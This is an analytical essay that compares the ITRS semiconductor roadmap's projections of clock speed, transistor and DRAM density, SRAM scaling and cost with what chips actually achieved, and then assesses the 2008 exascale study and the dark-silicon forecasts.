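Here α is the share of gates that switch in a cycle, C is the total capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock rate. Voltage matters most because it is squared.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described a way to shrink transistors that became known as Dennard scaling. If every length and the supply voltage shrink by a factor of S, each gate's capacitance also falls by a factor of S, and the gate can switch S times as fast. A gate's power is proportional to its capacitance times the voltage squared times the switching frequency, so it falls by a factor of S². The gate's area falls by the same factor, so power per unit of area stays constant. Chipmakers could therefore fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without extra heat.

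The rule fails if voltage stops falling. According to *Scaling*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, gates at constant voltage could in principle switch S² times as fast. But the power of each gate would rise by a factor of S instead of falling by a factor of S², and power per unit of area would rise by a factor of S³. For one node, where S is about 1.4, the same area would produce almost three times as much heat.

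The clock speeds projected in the 2001 edition depended on voltage continuing to fall. For high-performance processors, the edition projected a supply voltage of 1.1 V in 2001, 0.7 V in 2007 and 0.4 V in 2016, with power rising from 130 to 288 watts. A 17-fold increase in clock frequency, combined with a 7.6-fold fall in the square of the voltage, raises power by a factor of 2.3. This is close to the projected 2.2-fold rise, so at first sight the projections are consistent.

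They agree only if αC stays constant, though, and the same edition projected a 32-fold increase in density on chips of constant area. If capacitance per transistor falls in line with half-pitch, by a factor of six, total capacitance still rises more than fivefold. Power would then be about five times the projected limit, before counting any leakage. The System Drivers chapter gave a worse estimate, that processors built with existing design techniques would exceed the limits of their packages by more than 20 times by the end of the period. The alternative was to put less logic on the chip or leave more of it idle.

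The two chapters were also inconsistent about cooling. System Drivers estimated that affordable packages with forced-air cooling could remove 50 watts per square centimetre by 2016. The central tables allowed 288 watts on a chip of 310 square millimetres, or 93 watts per square centimetre.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor is never completely off. Below a gate voltage called the threshold, the current through it falls exponentially but doesn't reach zero. At room temperature, cutting this leakage tenfold requires lowering the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts, and usually closer to 100. That minimum depends on temperature, not size, so making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it.

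A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, so if designers lower the supply alone, the chip slows down. If they lower the threshold as well, leakage rises steeply. Suppose a transistor has a threshold of 0.3 V and a supply of 1.1 V. Cutting the supply to 0.4 V and the threshold in proportion would lower the threshold by 0.19 V. If leakage rises tenfold for every 0.1 V drop in threshold, each transistor would leak about 80 times as much, on a chip with 32 times as many transistors.

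Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) names two limits: the difficulty of lowering voltage below 1 V, and leakage through the gate insulator. High-κ materials reduced that leakage, but they could not change how sharply a transistor turns off, and clock rates did not start rising again.

Variation between transistors made low voltages even harder to achieve. In a talk on processor design, Naffziger (2006) showed chips of the same design whose top speeds varied by a factor of 1.25 and whose leakage varied by a factor of more than three. The slowest gates on a chip limit its speed, while the smallest gates account for most of its leakage. Designers can raise the voltage to speed up the slow gates, but power rises with the square of the voltage.

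In 2016 Intel's desktop processors still needed more than 1 V at full speed. At the 2001 voltage of 1.1 V, the roadmap's 28.8 GHz processor would have used about 2,200 watts, even with no increase in αC. Intel's actual processors were rated far lower, at up to 130 watts in Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* and up to 165 watts for its mainstream server processors of 2016, compared with the 288 watts the roadmap had projected.

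Chipmakers used the extra transistors to add processor cores instead of making each core faster. A footnote in the 2001 edition already explained that two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage match the throughput of one fast core while using a quarter of the switching power. AI accelerators take this approach much further. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, runs at just under 2 GHz, which Intel's processors had reached in 2001. For AI compute forecasts, clock rate has therefore been nearly constant, and almost all growth in performance per chip has to come from the other factors.

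### How the projections changed between editions

The first major revision made the projections less accurate. The 2003 edition's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* raised the projected clock rate by 38% for both 2007 and 2016, and added a projection of 53 GHz for 2018.

| | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition | Intel desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate in 2007 (GHz) | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
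| Clock rate in 2016 (GHz) | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Projected growth, 2007–16 | 17% a year | 17% a year | 8% a year | 4% a year |
| Supply voltage in 2016 (V) | 0.4 | above 0.5 | 0.8 | above 1 |

Most of the increase probably came from reducing the minimum cycle length. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) describes a change from 16 to 12 FO4 delays, on the grounds that advances in circuits and architecture had made shorter cycles possible. That change alone would raise every later projected clock rate by a third. The reduction must have looked reasonable in 2003, when Intel's products had been running ahead of the roadmap for two years.

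Clock speeds had stalled by 2005. Intel had cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the clock race between Intel and AMD had practically come to a standstill. This evidence puts the end of clock growth two or three years before the 2007 date given by Shape of Code. Yet in July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the new proposals "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several scaling parameters, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The 2005 edition of the roadmap still projected that clock rates would rise 17% a year.

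The 2005 edition also made the power problem look much smaller. It put the excess over package limits at nearly four times by 2020, whereas the 2001 edition had put it at more than 20 times by 2016. Much of the improvement seems to have come from a more optimistic assumption about cooling, because the estimated package limit rose from 50 to 200 watts per square centimetre. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) dropped that assumption and capped high-performance processors at 64 watts per square centimetre.

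The 2007 edition finally cut the projected clock speed for 2007 to 4.7 GHz, half of what the 2003 edition had projected, and reduced later growth from 17% to 8% a year. A footnote attributes the changes to the recent slowdown in clock rates and the need to keep each chip within about 200 watts. The group responsible for transistors kept its own 17% target, so from this edition on, projected clock speed no longer rose automatically with transistor speed.

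Even so, the new projection for 2016 was more than twice the actual speed. Much of that error was there from the start. IBM's POWER6 server processor did run at 4.7 GHz in 2007, but Intel's desktop processors ran at 3.0 GHz, so the 2007 edition's starting figure was 1.6 times the speed of the chips most people used.

By 2011 the projected growth had fallen to about 4% a year, and the 2013 edition kept that rate. That rate has held up well. The peak speed of Intel's desktop processors rose from 3.9 GHz in 2011 to 6.2 GHz in 2024, or 3.6% a year, although the latest chips reach their peak on only one or two cores at a time and use over 250 watts under full load. The contributors also started checking their model more thoroughly against real chips. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* describes how they calibrated it for the 2013 update using data from chip factories and a specialist firm's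 structural analyses of products on sale.

### Did the industry see it coming?

The researcher Sebastian Nickel found that engineers had known about the limits long before they mattered. Dennard's 1974 paper says that leakage below the threshold voltage does not scale as desired. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines for transistor design up to 2004, with a section on why the threshold voltage can't keep falling. They concluded that leakage would remain manageable over that period, and it more or less did. The 1995 and 2003 editions of a standard textbook warned that power was becoming a dominant concern and that no new technology was in sight to relieve it. The 2001 ITRS also discusses the leakage problems.

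Nickel was therefore puzzled by how late the numbers changed. The 2001 edition gave three reasons why clock rates could not keep doubling with each generation, and the 2003 and 2005 editions gave four. The contributors did not add the limit on a chip's total power until 2007.

The change was a little less abrupt than that suggests. The 2005 list does mention heat, but as an argument against very short stages, which the model had already ruled out. Heat did not reduce the projected 17% a year from faster transistors, which made up nearly all the projected growth. Most of the pessimistic revision to the voltage projections also came in 2003, rather than in 2007 as Nickel describes. The 2001 edition projected 0.5 V by 2013, while the 2003 edition moved that beyond 2018 and raised the figure for 2007 from 0.7 to 1.1 V. So for four years the roadmap combined a more realistic voltage with an even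 faster clock, although P = αCV²f means that a higher voltage requires a lower clock speed to stay within the same power limit.

Nickel emailed several industry insiders to ask whether the early projections were failed predictions or ambitious targets that the contributors kept until they had to admit they couldn't meet them. Most of those who replied explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to choose: "I cannot comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts." He added that predicting the future is difficult and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

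Dennard's remark fairly describes the 1990s, when experts who expected scaling to slow down were repeatedly wrong about half-pitch. It also makes sense as advice to a chipmaker, which loses more by giving up on a goal too early than by pursuing one it never reaches. But even if 28.8 GHz was a sensible goal, a forecaster who uses it in a calculation gets an answer almost seven times too high.

The roadmap's contributors changed their clock speed projection about two years after clock rates had stalled in products on sale, and more than thirty years after Dennard and his colleagues had described the obstacle. A forecaster in 2001 could have done better using only the roadmap. Its System Drivers chapter warned of a 20-fold excess in power. If voltage is fixed, power rises in proportion to clock rate, so removing the excess means dividing the projected 28.8 GHz by 20, which gives 1.4 GHz. If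 voltage has to rise along with clock rate, power grows roughly as the cube of clock rate, so the divisor is only 2.7, which gives 10.6 GHz. This range is wide, but it includes the 4.2 GHz that Intel reached and lies far below the published projection.

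## How well were transistor density, memory and cost projected?

Transistor density was among the 2001 edition's most accurate long-range projections. The densest processors of 2016 came within about 10% of the value projected for that year. DRAM was about 30% less dense than projected, and a standard chip held only an eighth of the projected number of bits. Memory in 2016 was somewhat cheaper than the cost table implied. Since then, density and cost have both improved more slowly than the table's rate.

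### Transistors per chip

The tables in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) put 8.8 billion transistors on a high-performance processor of 310 square millimetres in 2016. These are published figures for chips that went on sale that year:

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Millions per cm² | Share of projected density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 projection | 8.8 | 310 | 2,854 | – |
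| Apple A10 (phones) | 3.3 | 125 | 2,640 | 93% |
| Nvidia P100 (AI accelerator) | 15.3 | 610 | 2,508 | 88% |
| Nvidia GP104 (graphics) | 7.2 | 314 | 2,293 | 80% |
| Intel 24-core Xeon (servers) | 7.2 | 456 | 1,579 | 55% |

Projected density doubles every three years, so the P100 was about half a year behind schedule and the Xeon was two and a half years behind. Intel was already behind in January 2002, when it released its first 130 nm Pentium 4 with 38 million transistors per square centimetre, 55% of the 69 million projected for desktop-class chips in 2001. Intel's density then grew about as fast as projected.

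A chip's transistor count also depends on its area, and the accuracy of the projection depends on which row a forecaster picks. The processor row gives 42% fewer transistors than the P100 has. The row for ASICs, which are chips designed for a particular task, allows up to 572 square millimetres and 16.3 billion transistors, only 7% more than the P100 has.

The 572 mm² limit came from lithography. Machines of the time could expose 800 mm² at once, and the contributors thought keeping the field that large would become too expensive. Equipment makers settled on 858 mm², and Nvidia's H100 measures 814 mm². If the 2001 schedule is extended past 2016 at the same pace, the H100 reached 86% of the projected density in 2022. Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which joins two chips of roughly 800 mm² each, reached about 72%.

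A projected transistor count can also be right because errors in area and density offset each other. The 2001 ITRS projected 2.2 billion transistors for 2010, and Intel's largest Xeon of that year had 2.3 billion, but with more than twice the projected area and less than half the projected density. By contrast, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted in April 2002 that chips would have 10 billion transistors by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014).

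### How feature size turns into density

The roadmap converts half-pitch into density with an area factor, which is the area of a basic circuit measured in squared half-pitches:

cell area = A × F²

Here F is the half-pitch and A is the area factor. Halving F cuts the circuit's area to a quarter if A stays constant, but if A changes, even a perfect half-pitch projection gives the wrong density.

The 2001 ITRS set A at 320 in every year for a four-transistor logic gate. At 22 nm, such a gate covers 0.155 square micrometres (µm²). The model leaves half of the logic area unused, so each gate needs 0.31 µm², which gives about 1,300 million transistors per square centimetre. SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, packs almost six times as many transistors into the same area. The headline figure of 2,854 million therefore assumes that SRAM supplies about two-thirds of the transistors.

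Only about 1 billion of the P100's 15.3 billion transistors are in its main on-chip memories, a much smaller share than the model assumed. Under the model, that mix should have given the chip about half the density it had. TSMC also made it on a process with a half-pitch of 32 nm, not 22 nm, which should have halved its density again. Its logic therefore took up about a quarter of the area per transistor, measured in squared half-pitches, that the contributors had assumed. The density projection was accurate for this chip because two large errors nearly cancelled.

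Some of that improvement may come from how Nvidia counts transistors, but much of it is real. Kahng reports in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the ITRS had used an area factor of 175 for a logic gate since 2009. That change alone gives 1.8 times the density that the old factor gave at the same half-pitch. Kahng, who co-chaired the group responsible for these models, warned in 2013 that area factors might change from one node to the next. He thought the assumption that density doubles with each node "may be already long past".

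### The DRAM cell

A DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor and uses one transistor to access it. The 2001 ITRS projected that the cell's area factor (its area divided by the square of the half-pitch) would fall from 8 to 6 in 2003 and to 4 in 2011, so its projections for 2013 and 2016 both assume 4. At a half-pitch of 22 nm, this gives a cell of 0.0019 µm² and a 64-gigabit chip of 238 mm².

Jeongdong Choe, of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, has measured many of the DRAM chips on sale. The densities below use his definition of a gigabit, 2³⁰ bits, so the roadmap's 28.9 billion bits per square centimetre becomes 0.269 gigabits per square millimetre.

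| DRAM chip | Capacity (gigabits) | Gigabits per mm² | Cell area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 projection for 2016 | 64 | 0.269 | 0.0019 |
| Samsung 18 nm, 2016 | 8 | 0.189 | 0.0026 |
| SK hynix 21 nm, 2016 | 8 | 0.149 | 0.0035 |
| CXMT 16 nm, analysed in 2025 | 16 | 0.239 | 0.0020 |

The Samsung figures and the SK hynix density come from Choe (2017), whose measured line spacings also give the cell area. Samsung's half-pitch was smaller than projected, which alone would have made the cell a third smaller. But the cell had an area of eight times the half-pitch squared, instead of four times, so it was a third larger than projected.

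The industry calls this design "6F²", although the measured cells are closer to 8F². The chip made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, shows the same discrepancy. Its lines are 41.7 nm apart in one direction and 47.9 nm in the other, according to Choe (2025), so each cell covers 7.8F², where F is the 16 nm feature size. Calculating DRAM density from the process and cell names therefore gives a figure about 30% too high.

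DRAM makers did not pass the density projected for 2016 until around 2020. Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM* lists 0.299 gigabits per square millimetre for Samsung's chips of that generation and 0.315 for the Micron chip that followed in 2021. Between Samsung's 2016 chip and Micron's 2021 chip, the best density rose by about 11% a year, compared with the 33% a year the roadmap projected.

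Projections of chip capacity were much further off than projections of density, mainly because manufacturers preferred small chips. Samsung's 8-gigabit chip measured only 42 square millimetres. Of the eightfold error in capacity, a factor of 5.6 came from area and 1.4 from density. The density error is the one that matters for forecasting total memory supply, since manufacturers can always make more chips.

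### Still waiting for 4F²

The smallest possible cell where two sets of parallel lines cross is two half-pitches (2F) on each side, for an area of 4F². To fit, the transistor has to stand upright under its capacitor. The 2001 tables gave 2011 as the date for this cell, but as of December 2026 no manufacturer sells DRAM built this way in volume.

Samsung is probably the closest of the three largest makers to mass-producing 4F² DRAM. It confirmed a working chip in March 2026 and plans to test quality in 2027 and start mass production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square* (2026). Samsung has not officially announced a date. The design needs a new channel material and a second wafer, bonded to the first, for the supporting circuits. SK hynix will use a different cell structure for its move below 10 nm, according to *Samsung,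 SK Hynix diverge on cell design for sub-10nm DRAM in 2028* (Wang, 2026). TrendForce cites a report by the Korean outlet The Elec that SK hynix plans to adopt 4F² one generation later than Samsung.

CXMT may be the first company to bring 4F² DRAM to market. It said in October that it would send customers samples of a 4F² server memory module by the end of 2026, with wider production depending on their tests and on demand (EconoTimes, *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options* (2026)). Export controls keep CXMT from buying EUV machines, so it gains more than its rivals from a better cell. If the area factor falls by a third, a 16 nm process makes cells as small as those from a conventional 13 nm process. CXMT has not confirmed its yields or shipment volumes (Nam, *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026)).

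Micron has rejected the 4F² cell. Its president, Scott DeBoer, said in October 2026 that the company had evaluated the design and found that it added complexity and cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*. He argues that capacitor spacing limits bit density and that either kind of cell can fit under capacitors at a given spacing, as 郑 (2026) reports in *长鑫押注4F²，美光不跟*. If he is right, the area factor was the wrong quantity to project, and moving from 6F² to 4F² would not have delivered the full 50% gain in density. Micron plans to keep the 6F² cell for several more generations and then stack cells in three dimensions.

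The 1992 edition overestimated DRAM capacity by even more, although it underestimated how quickly feature sizes would shrink. It projected 0.10 µm features for 2007, and the table that Spencer and Seidel reprint shows 16-gigabit DRAM projected for the same year. Most DRAM chips sold in 2007 held 512 megabits or 1 gigabit. The projected chip would have measured 1,000 square millimetres, and DRAM makers never sold anything close to that size.

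Even on such a chip, 16 gigabits would leave 5.8F² per bit for the cell and its surroundings, where F is the half-pitch. If cells filled 57% of the chip, as the 2001 edition assumed for 2007, each would have had to fit into 3.3F², which is smaller than the 4F² cell the industry is still trying to bring to market. The 1992 projection seems to have extended the old pattern of four times as many bits every three years without a check on whether the cells would fit.

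### On-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking

SRAM kept to the 2001 schedule for longer than DRAM. The projected area factor of 106 gives a cell of 0.051 µm² in 2016, and Intel's 14 nm process had a cell of 0.050 µm² two years earlier. Progress then slowed sharply. TSMC's cell measured 0.027 µm² at 7 nm and 0.021 µm² in its 5 nm process of 2020. It was still 0.021 µm² in the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process in 2023, although logic had become about 1.6 times denser.

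SRAM made on the newest processes, TSMC's 2 nm and Intel's 18A, stores about 38 megabits per square millimetre, less than 20% more than on the generation before. On the 2001 schedule, extended at one doubling every three years, SRAM would have reached that density in 2021 and about 120 megabits per square millimetre in 2026.

Kahng described two of the causes in 2013. In a FinFET, the width of a transistor has to be a whole number of fins, and an SRAM cell needs some of its transistors to be stronger than others so that reading a bit doesn't flip it. He calculated that meeting both requirements would raise the cell's area factor from 60 to 67. Small random differences between transistors can also stop a cell from storing its value, and the 2011 ITRS already treated SRAM failures as a significant problem. Designers can reduce the failures by making the cell larger, which lowers density, or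 by raising its voltage, which uses more power.

The stall in SRAM scaling cancels much of the gain from a new node for accelerators, which keep data in SRAM close to their arithmetic circuits. Suppose SRAM and logic each fill half of a chip. If logic becomes 1.6 times denser and SRAM doesn't shrink, the same design fits into 81% of its former area, so overall density rises by a factor of only 1.23. Forecasters who apply a foundry's logic density to a whole chip will therefore overstate its transistor count.

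### Cost per transistor

The 2001 ITRS gave an "affordable" cost of 0.54 microcents per transistor for 2016, or $48 for a processor with 8.8 billion transistors. Adding back the contributors' 60% profit margin gives an implied price of about $120. The same calculation for 2001 gives about $670 for a chip of the same area, so the table implies that the price of a top processor would fall by more than 80% from 2001 to 2016.

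Intel sold its 7.2-billion-transistor Xeon with 22 active cores for $4,115, or 57 microcents per transistor, about 40 times the price the table implied. A forecaster who used the table to estimate what buyers would pay for computing power would have been far too low.

As an estimate of manufacturing cost, 0.54 microcents was much better. The relevant formula is:

cost per transistor = cost per area of finished wafer / transistors per area

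Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that TSMC charged about $4,000 for a 16 nm wafer, or $5.60 per square centimetre. At the P100's density, this comes to 0.22 microcents per transistor, excluding the cost of defective chips, wasted wafer edges and packaging. Even if those costs doubled the figure, it would still be below the projection.

Wafer prices now rise almost as fast as density. The 1992 edition projected that the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer would fall from $4.00 to $3.50 over 15 years. Khan and Mann estimate that TSMC's wafer prices rise from $5.60 per square centimetre at 16 nm to $24 at 5 nm. They calculated that a chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost $331 at 16 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Milind Shah of Google presented a more pessimistic estimate at a 2023 conference, that cost per transistor had been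 roughly flat since 28 nm, a process from about 2011.

The two estimates disagree about when the decline in cost per transistor ended, but neither shows a meaningful fall after 7 nm. The cost may even rise at 2 nm. TSMC says its 2 nm chips are about 1.15 times as dense as its 3 nm chips, while press reports put the wafer price at around $30,000, up from about $20,000. If those reports are right, each transistor costs about 30% more. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so all of these figures are uncertain, but there is no support at recent nodes for assuming that cost per transistor keeps halving every two years, as in the 2001 table.

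### Cost per bit

The table's projected DRAM figure for 2016 is 0.042 microcents per bit, or $3.60 per gigabyte. Adding back the 35% margin that the contributors had subtracted gives a price of about $5.50. Contract prices for PC memory in 2016 ranged from roughly $3 to $4.50 per gigabyte, so memory was cheaper than projected even though it was less dense.

The match owes a lot to luck, because the starting price was too high and the projected decline was too fast, and these errors partly offset each other. The contributors had extended a price trend that they documented with analysts' reports from the mid-1990s, and DRAM prices had collapsed since then. Their figure for 2001 implies about $1,000 per gigabyte, but by the end of that year PC memory cost less than $200. Prices then fell by a factor of less than 70 by 2016, while the table projected a fall by a factor of 183.

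The error that matters after 2016 is that the table's costs fall too fast. Extending its halving every two years to 2025 gives a price of about $0.25 per gigabyte. DRAMeXchange, which tracks memory prices, put the contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte, at $1.35 in March 2025 and $9.30 in December. Manufacturers were phasing out DDR4, an older type of memory, so its price rose unusually steeply, but prices of newer types rose too. Prices kept rising in 2026. Borecraft's *Samsung pushes its next DRAM node out to 2027* (2026) cites a TrendForce report of a 146% increase in Samsung's average memory price in the first quarter.

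These prices reflect a shortage, driven largely by demand for AI memory, rather than a sudden rise in the cost of making a bit. They will probably fall once manufacturers add capacity, as they did after earlier shortages. But Borecraft links Samsung's delay of its next DRAM generation partly to the high profits on its existing production lines, so high prices can also delay the density improvements that would lower them. For a forecast of computing power per dollar a year or two ahead, memory market conditions can matter more than any projection of cell size. In 2025 they changed the price of a gigabyte of DDR4 almost sevenfold in nine months, while a new DRAM generation typically adds 20 to 30% to density.

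## What became of earlier compute forecasts built on roadmap numbers?

Forecasts built on ITRS numbers were mostly too optimistic about ordinary arithmetic and too pessimistic about the arithmetic that AI uses. A 2008 study of future supercomputers predicted improvements in energy efficiency about three years too early. The 2007 ITRS overestimated the speed of a consumer chip of a given size by a factor of about four. Neither allowed for circuits that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers, which now let an AI chip do about 16 times as many operations per transistor as it can with its ordinary circuits.

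### The 2008 exascale study

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame whether engineers could build an exaflops supercomputer, one that performs 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, by 2015. Kogge recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that this deadline allowed half the time the previous thousandfold advance had taken. His study group relied heavily on the ITRS for its assumptions about future chips, and it had to keep the machine's power use within 20 megawatts.

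The group's most ambitious design used technology it expected in 2013. Each chip had 742 simple cores with four arithmetic units each, running at 1.5 GHz, which gives 4.5 trillion flops. The group forecast that the whole machine would need 223,872 of these chips and use 67 MW, more than three times the 20 MW target.

Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, compare that design with two real machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Frontier and its predecessor, Summit. Frontier was the first supercomputer to pass one exaflops on the standard benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers.

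| | DARPA's goal | 2008 design | Summit | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2015 | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 |
| Speed (exaflops) | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| Power (MW) | 20 | 67 | 9.8 | 21 |
| Billion flops per watt | 50 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 52.2 |
| Nodes | – | 223,872 | 4,608 | 9,472 |

Frontier met the efficiency goal seven years late. Summit, however, had matched the 2008 design's efficiency by 2018. Kogge and Dally calculate that a machine 6.7 times Summit's size would have reached about one exaflops at about 67 MW, but nobody built one. The last four years of the delay therefore reflect how much power and money the US government was willing to spend, as well as the state of the technology.

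DARPA's date was also ahead of the historical trend. Extrapolating the speeds of the fastest supercomputers up to 2008 would have put the first exaflops machine in 2018, according to Kogge and Dally. Growth in those speeds slowed from about 2013.

Later official dates moved too. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper, assumed delivery in 2018 for under $200 million and less than 20 MW. The Next Platform later reported that the date had slipped to 2020 and then to 2023–25. The last revision proved slightly too pessimistic. Frontier cost about $600 million, three times the 2010 limit, and that error matters as much as the delay when forecasting operations per dollar.

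### What the study took from the roadmap

The roadmap's feature sizes caused little of the delay. The 2008 design assumed "32 nm" technology in 2013, which must mean half-pitch, since Intel was already selling chips it called "32 nm" in early 2010. The 2007 ITRS projected a 45 nm half-pitch in 2010 and the next full step, 32 nm, in 2013. TSMC reached a 32 nm half-pitch in 2014 with a process it called "20 nm". Summit's Nvidia V100 accelerators were made on a TSMC process called "12 nm" with the same half-pitch, so Summit achieved the projected efficiency with wires of the projected size.

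Kogge's group also avoided the roadmap's worst projection, the 2007 edition's clock rates, which would have reached about 7.5 GHz in 2013. The group chose 1.5 GHz, and the V100 runs at up to 1.53 GHz. Each V100 performs 7.8 trillion 64-bit flops at 300 watts, or 26 billion per watt, compared with 30 billion per watt for a node in the 2008 design. That is a very good forecast for a chip nine years away, although the group was aiming for an earlier date.

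The group and the roadmap were both too pessimistic about cooling. The 2007 ITRS projected that affordable heat removal from a packaged chip would stay "almost flat", and the 2008 design allowed 150 watts per node, excluding its routing chip. Frontier's accelerators use about 500 watts each. Its water-cooled cabinets can take up to 400 kilowatts, compared with the maximum of 120 kilowatts assumed in the study.

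The low limit increased power use because it spread the work over so many small nodes. At 150 watts each, the nodes accounted for only 34 of the 67 MW, and most of the rest went to moving data between them and to other support equipment. Frontier has fewer than a twentieth as many nodes. Kogge and Dally identify errors in the group's own 2008 design. They conclude that it had too many endpoints and lost too much power to data movement, and they say the group underestimated how many arithmetic units a single instruction could control.

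Data movement was also a problem for conventional designs. An estimate in slides from HPC User Forum gives a conventional exascale machine 62.5 MW for its processors, 125 MW for memory and 24 MW for the network. A forecaster who projected only the energy of arithmetic would have left out about 70% of the total.

Other expected obstacles turned out to be manageable. Al Geist of Oak Ridge recalls serious concern in 2009 that exascale systems might be impossible, partly because parts might fail faster than a program could save its progress. Exascale programs would also have to split their work a billion ways, when the largest on record had reached about 100,000. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) explains that Frontier still needs billion-way parallelism, but handles much of it inside large nodes with several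 accelerators each.

DARPA had wanted a thousandfold gain in memory and data transfer too, and Frontier fell far short of that. Among the fastest machines, memory capacity per flops has fallen more than tenfold since 2008, and memory bandwidth per flops more than threefold. Kothe (2023) likewise says in *Exascale Reflections* that computing power has "significantly outpaced" memory capacity and speed. Kogge and Dally therefore conclude that Frontier met the exascale goals for programs dominated by arithmetic, but not for those limited by memory.

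For AI the delay was shorter, because neural networks rarely need 64-bit numbers. Summit's V100s can together perform about 3.5 exaflops at 16-bit precision, and in 2018 a genomics program on Summit sustained 1.88 × 10¹⁸ mixed-precision operations per second. By that measure, exascale computing arrived three years late instead of seven, at about half the power limit. Kogge and Dally list machine learning and short number formats among the things the 2008 study missed.

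### Dark silicon

If transistors shrink faster than their power use falls, a chip eventually holds more of them than it can run at once. Engineers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon". The 2001 ITRS warned that processors would exceed their power limits 20-fold by 2016, which implies that only about 5% of the logic could have run at full speed at the same time.

That figure depends on the projected clock rate, and designers ran the logic at about a seventh of that speed. They could also save power in other ways, such as clock gating, which stops the clock in idle circuits. JEITA's *第2章 WG1 設計* (2008), a report by the Japanese electronics industry's roadmap committee, cites a case in which clock gating cut a chip's power to a fifth of its previous level.

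Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011). They wanted to know how much faster processors could become by adding cores, and they combined three models:

- A device model gave the speed and power of transistors in each generation from 45 nm to 8 nm. One version used ITRS projections and the other used more conservative ones.
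- A core model used measurements of real processors to find the best available trade-off between a core's speed, area and power.
- A multicore model filled a chip with such cores, within a fixed area and a limit of 125 watts, and estimated how fast a set of parallel programs would run.

The third model includes Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra cores. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, then:

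speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With 64 cores, a program that is 99% parallel runs 39 times as fast as on one core, but a program that is 90% parallel runs only 8.8 times as fast.

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" used the ITRS projections to calculate that 21% of a chip would have to be powered off at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. Parallel programs would run 7.9 times as fast by 2024, on average, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled with each generation. A more conservative set of projections gave only 3.7 times.

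Desktop processors did somewhat better than the forecast. Intel's fastest quad-core model of 2009 had a base clock of 3.33 GHz and a power rating of 130 watts. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X of 2024 has 16 cores, a base clock of 4.3 GHz and a rating of 170 watts. The extra cores and faster clock together give a factor of 5.2, and each core does perhaps two to three times as much work per cycle. Programs that split well across cores should run roughly 10 to 15 times as fast, and the less parallel programs in the 2011 study probably gained less. This rough estimate is much closer to 7.9 than to 32.

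The conservative version's forecast seems to have been less accurate, even though its inputs were better. It assumed that clock rates would rise 6% per generation, or by a factor of 1.3 in total, and the two processors' base clocks differ by exactly that factor. The ITRS version assumed 31% per generation, or nearly fourfold in total. But the conservative version's forecast of 3.7 is further from the actual result, because the core model assumed that designers could not improve on the trade-offs available at 45 nm. In the ITRS version, the overestimate of clock rates offset much of the resulting underestimate.

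Chipmakers leave little of the silicon permanently dark. They use the area for memory, which needs less power than busy logic, and for specialised circuits that run only some of the time. A phone chip has separate blocks for video, photographs and neural networks, most of them idle at any moment. Such a power limit favours specialised hardware because a circuit that does one task efficiently is worth its area even if it is usually off.

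The 2011 forecast was much less useful for AI. It included chips organised like graphics processors but measured their speed on general parallel programs. Nvidia's GTX 480 of 2010 could perform 1.3 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second at 250 watts, and its RTX 4090 of 2022 can perform 83 trillion at 450 watts, a 61-fold increase in speed. These are peak speeds, which most programs never reach, but neural network training can use a good share of them because it consists largely of matrix multiplication.

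### The 2007 projection for a consumer chip

The 2007 ITRS projected the speed of a game console chip in 2022, but sources disagree about the figure. *The Technology Roadmap* (Kahng 2010), a set of lecture slides, gives 220 teraflops (trillion floating-point operations per second). JEITA gives 120 teraflops at 689 watts, and says the 2008 update cut this to 74.1 teraflops at 526 watts. The 2009 ITRS gives "more than 70" teraflops.

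JEITA's figure is almost certainly right, because the roadmap's model reproduces it. The model multiplied the number of processing engines on the chip by the speed of its transistors. According to JEITA's charts, the number of engines would rise from 8 in 2007 to 407 in 2022, a factor of 51. Transistor speed growing 17% a year for 15 years adds a factor of 10.5. IBM's Cell, the PlayStation 3 processor on which the contributors seem to have based the model, performed a little over 0.2 teraflops:

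0.22 × 51 × 10.5 ≈ 118 teraflops

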